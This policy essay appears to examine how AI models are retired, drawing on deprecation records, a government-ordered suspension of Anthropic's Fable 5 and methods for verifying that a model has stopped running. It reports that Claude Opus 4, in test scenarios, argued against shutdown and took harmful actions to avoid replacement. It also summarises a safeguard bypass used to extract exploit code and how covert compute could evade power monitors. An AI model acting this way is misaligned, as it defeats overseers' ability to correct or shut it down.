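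OpenAI has kept to its shutdown dates more reliably than to its notice periods. It promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, except for safety or compliance reasons. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both, citing neither reason. Between August and November it also added image models to the category that gets three months' notice, then gave exactly three months for gpt-image-2. Customers who had planned around the longer period could not complain to a regulator, because there was none.

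Google's record is the most varied. For eight rounds of shutdowns in the first half of 2026, Google recorded both the announcement and the shutdown, and each shutdown happened on the announced day. But Google had already postponed one of those dates. A customer noted in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, that Google had first planned to shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 31 March 2026, then moved the date to 1 June.

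The ninth round, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, did not happen. Google Cloud moved the retirement of all three to 16 October 2026. On 3 August Google removed the shutdown dates from its Gemini API documentation, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to those pages. In September Google told developers that the models were "not deprecated" and that it would keep running them until further notice, but only for customers who already used them. It said the restriction would preserve enough capacity for both old and new applications.

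Six of the seven rounds that Google completed on the original date consisted of preview models, which developers release for early testing. The two rounds whose dates it changed were families of production models. Google therefore tended to keep its dates when few customers were likely to depend on a model and to change them when many probably did. A licence condition would matter most for models that many customers depend on.

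The high overall success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers chose these dates themselves, usually only two to six months ahead, when they knew how many customers remained and which newer model would replace the old one. A developer that had to set the date at launch would not know either of these things.

Google has also started to replace some models without breaking the software that calls them. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash, less than five months after its general release, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An inspector checking whether a developer had retired a model would therefore need to know which model was handling requests for it.

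### Retirement without deletion

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back because it still had the model's weights. Anthropic secured the same ability in November 2025, when it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and of any model it uses heavily internally, for as long as the company exists.

Storing a model costs far less than running it. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but serving it to the public requires specialised chips. Anthropic described preservation as a small, low-cost first step and said it hoped to make some retired models available again as the cost of running them falls.

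Besides citing the loss to users and researchers, Anthropic gave a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and when testers left it no other options, it took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Anthropic thinks that making retirement less final, as well as training the model to respond differently, may reduce this behaviour. More speculatively, it said that models might have interests that retirement could harm.

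Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said the commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he wanted Anthropic to find ways to preserve some access to the models too. The commitment does not specify who would keep the weights if Anthropic closed.

A stored copy makes a mistaken shutdown easier to correct, which should make developers and regulators more willing to shut a model down. But a thief can steal the copy, and the developer can put the model back into service. A regulator that wanted a dangerous model gone permanently would have to require the developer to delete it as well as retire it.

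### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

The order barring foreign nationals from both models reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It relied on export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, and covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

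The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone. Its other models kept running. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 am on Saturday, so Anthropic had announced it within about seven hours of receiving the order.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that this was a narrow weakness and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

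Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supported this argument with tests. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders could repeat the test because most of the named models were publicly available. If the result is right, the shutdown did little to keep this particular ability from attackers.

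This was difficult partly because the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use in practice and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, a regulator could have set the threshold for a withdrawal before the emergency, though the companies drafting the scale have an interest in setting that threshold high.

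Customers lost access without notice, although they had been able to use the models for only three days. Businesses could use older Anthropic models or switch to another company's. The law firm Bristows explained in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that customers usually bear the financial risk under AI companies' standard contracts. Under many of these contracts, a government order excuses the company from providing the service but not the customer from paying. Bristows suggested that large customers negotiate a right to end the contract without penalty, or a lower fee if they have to use a weaker model. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not offer refunds in either of its announcements.

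The government seems to have wanted a short suspension. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

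To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department also required several security commitments before it would end the restriction, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's published list of commitments includes giving the government earlier access to some future models and computing capacity for its own tests.

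Anthropic withdrew its best models when they were new and commercially valuable, although it thought the order to do so was wrong. The withdrawal wasn't permanent, and Anthropic could reasonably expect to restore the models within weeks. We can't tell from this episode whether a developer would obey as quickly if an order had no prospect of reversal, or would go to court first.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

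In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

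On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in AI safety, and some of the later safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

The main example of ambiguity was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. A pause that starts at a threshold is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

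Anthropic gave protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers as an example of a safeguard that one company could not achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that this level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

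Anthropic also gave competition as a reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

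The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It will set safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

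According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In May 2025 Anthropic did introduce the stricter safeguards its policy required, so those who concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were now worth nothing went too far. But by Anthropic's own account, those safeguards came at a reasonable cost. When it dropped its commitment to pause, it had not yet reached the levels at which keeping that commitment might have become much more expensive.

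Anthropic was open about the change, which is better than quietly weakening the definitions. It had also said from the start that it would update the policy regularly. But a company that can amend its promise whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome has not really bound itself. The promises that Anthropic and other companies made in Seoul in 2024 have a similar weakness. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* pointed out that the text allows each company's approach to "evolve in the future".

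### Comparing the episodes

| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the developer bound? | No | Yes, by a government order | Only by a policy it could amend |
| Who bore the cost? | Users who preferred the model | Customers and Anthropic | Anthropic would have, if it had paused |
| Was a replacement ready? | Yes, but some users rejected it | Older models and rivals' models | No, a pause would have delayed the next model |
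| Were competitors bound? | No | No | No |
| What happened? | Restored within days, removed again six months later | Withdrawn within hours, restored after 19 days | Dropped before Anthropic had to pause |

Legal force is the most obvious difference between the order Anthropic obeyed and the promise it dropped. Defying an export control can lead to criminal charges, whereas dropping the voluntary promise led mainly to criticism. Anthropic made both decisions within four months, so a change in culture or leadership is unlikely to explain why it obeyed one and dropped the other.

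But the two demands also differed greatly in size. The order took two models off the market for less than three weeks, while a pause could have delayed all of Anthropic's more powerful models for an unknown time. A company might accept the first and resist the second even if both were legally binding. The comparison therefore supports the case for binding commitments but cannot show how much difference legal force would make by itself.

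Customers had more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic. GPT-4o's remaining supporters were mostly people who could cancel a subscription, so OpenAI could quickly lose revenue if it ignored them, and it was free to respond. Anthropic's customers could also complain in June 2026, but the company could not restore access without the government's agreement. If a licence set a retirement date, users who wanted to keep the model would probably complain to the regulator instead.

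Withdrawing a model was easier when it had a suitable replacement, but users and developers sometimes disagreed about what was suitable. OpenAI succeeded in removing GPT-4o on its second attempt, after it had changed its newer models and most users had moved to them. The count of retirement dates fits this pattern, since developers usually announce a retirement once they can recommend a successor. Developers cannot wait for a successor before a pause, because the pause is meant to delay that successor.

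Competitors were free to continue in all three cases, so the evidence cannot show whether developers would behave differently under a rule that applied to everyone. Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pause suggests they might, because the company recommended stricter measures for the whole industry than it would commit to alone. But a company risks little by supporting an industry-wide rule when no government is likely to adopt it.

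Two of the three episodes involve Anthropic, and most of the details come from the companies. Neither company has published what the withdrawals cost it, so nobody can calculate the lost income, as is roughly possible for a satellite. The episodes are well known because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. Most importantly, none of them involves a developer that promised at launch to withdraw a model on a certain date and reached that date while the model was still making money.

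## Which parts of the satellite condition would work for AI models

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers at any time, so a licence condition would rarely have to excuse a company that tried to comply and couldn't. Proving that the shutdown is permanent would be harder. A satellite in a graveyard orbit stays there, and anyone with tracking data can check, whereas a developer can bring a retired model back or keep using it in secret.

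### Being able to comply

A satellite operator has to save fuel for fifteen years or more to meet its disposal commitment, then estimate how much is left in a nearly empty tank. A developer needs no such reserve to shut down a hosted model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about seven hours of receiving the government's order. A licence for a hosted model could therefore leave out an exception for catastrophic failure like the one in the satellite rule. If the model still answered customers after its retirement date, the regulator could assume that the developer had chosen to keep it running.

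Penalties should also work better for AI models than for satellites. A fine can't make an operator move a satellite that has run out of fuel, so some fines for failed disposals would punish bad luck. A developer that misses its shutdown date can still shut the model down the next day, and a daily fine gives it a reason to.

A developer loses some of this control when it shares the weights. For instance, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control over access to their models and to take care with partners that hold the weights. A licence would have to go further and require the developer to write the retirement date into its contracts with hosting companies.

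### Retired models can return

A mistaken retirement does less harm if it can be reversed, but an AI regulator would then have to keep checking compliance for as long as the weights exist. By contrast, the FCC can close its file once a satellite reaches the right orbit.

Deleting the model, which O'Brien and colleagues included among the possible forms of shutdown, may not solve this. Weights are a computer file, so even if a developer shows an inspector that it has erased one copy, the inspector can't know whether there is another.

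Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it nor the regulator can recall them. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their guide because the restrictions they proposed would be "largely unenforceable". The developer could take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but people who already had the file could keep using it. Bristows compared this to American attempts to control strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the software was freely available around the world. It noted that frontier models usually need a data centre to run, which limits who can use a copy, but also that open models often overtake larger closed ones, usually several months later.

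In theory, a regulator could control the chips instead of the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would run only models approved by an international authority. This would give real confidence only if the authority controlled a large share of the world's AI chips, which a national licence could not achieve.

A developer can't keep a promise to retire a published model, so a regulator shouldn't accept one. The useful precedent in satellite law is the rule that an operator may not launch until it has submitted a compliant disposal plan. A regulator would likewise have to decide before publication whether it could accept the model being permanently available.

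### Checking that a model has stopped

Any customer can check whether a retired model is still available under its old name. It is harder to tell whether the developer is running it under a new one. A developer might do this if the old model is cheaper to run than its successor.

Researchers have developed ways to detect such substitutions from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Each picks some numbers more often than others, for example, so an auditor can ask for many one-word answers and compare the pattern of answers with one recorded earlier. The paper cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama, Meta's downloadable model, did not match the original weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute, such as an older release. It measures how unlikely each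 answer would be if the named model had written it. The auditor must be able to run the named model, so the developer of a closed model would have to cooperate.

These tests can't reach a model that only the developer's own staff use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warned that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators being able to see them. To find such use, an inspector would have to know what a data centre's chips were doing.

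One approach is to measure the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. He recorded the current during permitted work and set an alarm for anything different. The alarm caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. But an operator could defeat the alarm by training a model while the inspector was making the reference recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level was enough to hide one training run completely.

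Kimpson's test covered one chip and one small model, and it distinguished training a model from running one. Kimpson did not try to identify which model was running. A retired model answering questions from staff might look just like a permitted one.

Power readings are also a poor guide to how much work is hidden. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect meter. With a disguised schedule, the operator could hide at least 41 per cent of a chip's declared capacity. If the inspector could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted the strictest limits, the maximum fell to 5.9 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still be the capacity of 5,900 chips, probably plenty to run an old model for a company's own staff.

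Recording a data centre's traffic is more promising for identifying models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable into the building and compute a short code from all the data that passed. An auditor could later pick some of the codes and demand the original data behind them, and a separate secure facility could re-run the requests to check whether the declared model gives the same answers. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

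The device is still a design, exact re-running remains difficult, and the device would not cover a data centre unknown to the inspectors. To find such a data centre, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests satellite images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers and inspections for hidden rooms, partly modelled on nuclear inspectors' work.

Routine retirement hardly justifies intrusive inspections. A developer has little reason to use an obsolete model in secret when it has a better one, and little harm would come of it. After an emergency withdrawal, both the incentive and the potential harm are greater, because the model may be the company's best and could help to build the next one. A regulator with a limited budget should save intrusive inspections for emergency withdrawals.

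### What keeping the promise would cost

The inequality used for EchoStar-7 compares the cost of keeping a promise with what the company stands to lose by breaking it. No developer has published the income from a single old model, but company-wide figures allow a rough calculation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent. If a developer of this size earned 5 per cent of its revenue from a model due to retire, that model would bring in $850 million a quarter, or about $9.2 million a day.

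The loss depends mainly on where the customers go. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public software projects that had moved off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only 8 per cent of those that named their new model had switched to another company. The table applies that share to the hypothetical model's revenue, although large customers might behave differently.

| What customers do | Revenue lost in a year | Profit lost at a 15% margin |
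|---|---|---|
| All leave the developer | $3.4 billion | $510 million |
| 8% leave and the rest move to a newer model | $270 million | $40 million |

The true cost probably lies between the two columns. Retiring one model ends spending on the computing power that runs it, but not on the research and salaries that also reduce the company's margin.

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a fortieth of the smallest figure in the table. The minimum fine in S. 2938, the Senate testing bill, is $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is enough to outweigh the loss if most customers stay, but not if they all leave. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, more than every figure in the table except the $3.4 billion. None of these penalties applies to a missed retirement date, but they show how large a fine lawmakers have considered reasonable.

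The threat to future licences could be stronger for AI developers than for satellite operators. DISH might go years between applications, whereas frontier developers release new models every few months. If the next model would add 10 per cent to this developer's revenue, a 30-day delay in licensing it would cost about $550 million in sales. A regulator willing to delay the licence might not need to impose a large fine.

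### When retirement suits the developer

Developers also gain from retiring models. Anthropic says that it does so "to ensure capacity for new model releases", much as a satellite operator clears a position for a replacement. That capacity is valuable at present. Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to computing power bought at short notice, for much more than it pays under long contracts.

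But satellite operators acting out of self-interest often moved an old satellite out of the way without raising it high enough for proper disposal. Google similarly closed Gemini 2.5 to new customers but left it running for existing ones. A developer could keep a profitable old model running this way for years, and a developer without a successor model would have no use for the computing capacity that a shutdown would free.

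Developers' financial incentive to shut down old models may also weaken as they build more data centres. Nolan reported that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If this spending makes capacity cheaper, keeping an old model running will cost less.

### Customers who aren't ready

Kim estimated that software projects made 82 per cent of their moves away from retired models after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days among all the changes he matched. Some of the late projects had not been broken in the meantime because they were no longer in active use. Others failed without anyone noticing, including an application for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared.

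Experience did not seem to reduce the share of late changes. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 per cent of the changes came late both the first time and afterwards, although the later changes arrived sooner. The sample is small, but the result weakens the argument that regular retirements would teach customers to prepare.

Customers were less likely to move late when they had longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and about 89 per cent of moves away from them were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for a programming interface, and 13 per cent of moves were late. Across the retirements that Kim compared, doubling the notice cut the odds of a late change by roughly 60 per cent. The OpenAI case may exaggerate the effect, because customers had to rewrite their software rather than just change a model's name, which gave them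 more reason to plan.

Customers who had not switched to another model in time would press the regulator to delay a shutdown. Even the government that ordered Mythos 5 offline let it return two weeks later for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The FCC has an easier task because an operator can usually move customers to a replacement satellite before it retires the old one. If a hospital or power company said it could not switch in time, an AI regulator would probably extend the date, and developers would come to expect extensions.

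### A condition for a hosted model

The terms below show how a regulator might adapt the satellite condition to a model that runs only on servers the developer controls or has under contract. The periods and amounts are illustrative. Emergency withdrawal would need a separate clause with no notice period.

| Clause | What the licence would require | Satellite failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Permission to offer the model ends two years after release unless the regulator renews it | The FCC did not define "useful life", so operators chose the date |
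| End state | No customer can use the model under any name or through any host, except a limited number of approved researchers | Operators cleared their own positions but stopped too low |
| Weights | The developer keeps a secured copy and needs a new licence to offer it again | Fuel and charged batteries left on board can make a dead satellite burst |
| Notice | Customers get a year's warning and two short trial shutdowns | DISH discovered its fuel shortage three months before the planned disposal |
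| Proof | The regulator tests public access, and a senior manager signs a statement about internal use | The FCC does little checking when a geostationary satellite retires |
| Security | The developer posts 90 days of the model's revenue and forfeits a day's revenue for each day it is late | DISH paid 2–3% of what the last part of the climb would have cost |
| Extension | The regulator can add a year at a time after new safety tests | The FCC routinely extended licences, and operators judged whether their own satellites were fit to continue |

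The trigger is the easiest clause to attack, because a fixed date may remove a safe model for no gain. This objection seems decisive if nobody can extend the date. If renewal is allowed, the developer must show by that date that its safety assessment still holds. Even then, a harmless model with few users might not earn enough to pay for the tests, and the developer would drop it.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A shutdown date set at launch would be clearer than the order of June 2026, but only the renewal tests would ground the shutdown decision in facts about the model.

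The end state has to be explicit so that a developer can't retire a model in name only, as happened with Claude Opus 3. But a strict definition would hurt research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the summaries of biomedical papers. In 42 per cent of them, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. An exception for researchers would let others repeat that work, but a developer could stretch it to cover ordinary customers. The regulator, not the developer, should therefore limit how many people the exception covers.

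For a model with dangerous abilities, the risk of theft may justify requiring deletion, even though an inspector can't fully verify that every copy is gone. For ordinary models, a secured copy is worth keeping. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties. The same rule for stored weights would give developers a reason to protect a model that no longer earns them money.

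A year's notice would take up half of a two-year licence, and the developer might have to give it before it knew what would replace the model. Many customers might also miss it. Kim found cases where the warning email went to a contractor who had set up the account, and he recommended putting warnings in the model's responses, where software could detect them. Trial shutdowns would reach customers who ignored even those warnings, and would also prove that the off switch works. They would cause real disruption, but only for an hour, at an announced time, and the model would still be available afterwards.

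The regulator could check that public access has ended by recording the model's characteristic answers before the shutdown date and looking for them afterwards in the developer's other products. The developer's statement about internal use is much weaker evidence because it depends on the developer's honesty. Legal protection for employees who report a false statement could make it more credible. California's SB 53 already requires developers to give staff who handle serious safety risks a yearly notice of their whistleblower rights, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

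For the hypothetical model, 90 days of revenue would be about $830 million. If a surety charged 2 per cent a year, the bond would cost $17 million annually, or 0.5 per cent of the model's revenue. The developer would forfeit everything it earned from the model after the shutdown date and still have to pay for the computing power, so keeping the model available would normally lose money. Recalculating the bond each quarter would keep it in line with revenue if the model became unexpectedly popular. The accounting is the weak point, because a chatbot subscription covers several models and the developer would decide how much of the fee to attribute to the old one. A small company might also be unable to find a surety, which would favour the largest developers.

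Extensions would put the most pressure on the regulator. The developer would apply at least six months before the shutdown date, repeat the safety tests with current methods and report how many of its major customers had tried a replacement. A popular model would probably pass year after year. A limit on the number of extensions would stop this, but it would again force developers to withdraw safe models because of their age. It would be better to let a model stay in service as long as it keeps passing, provided the regulator publishes the results and has refused at least some extensions. The clause would then work mostly as a regular safety inspection, and it would force few models out of service.
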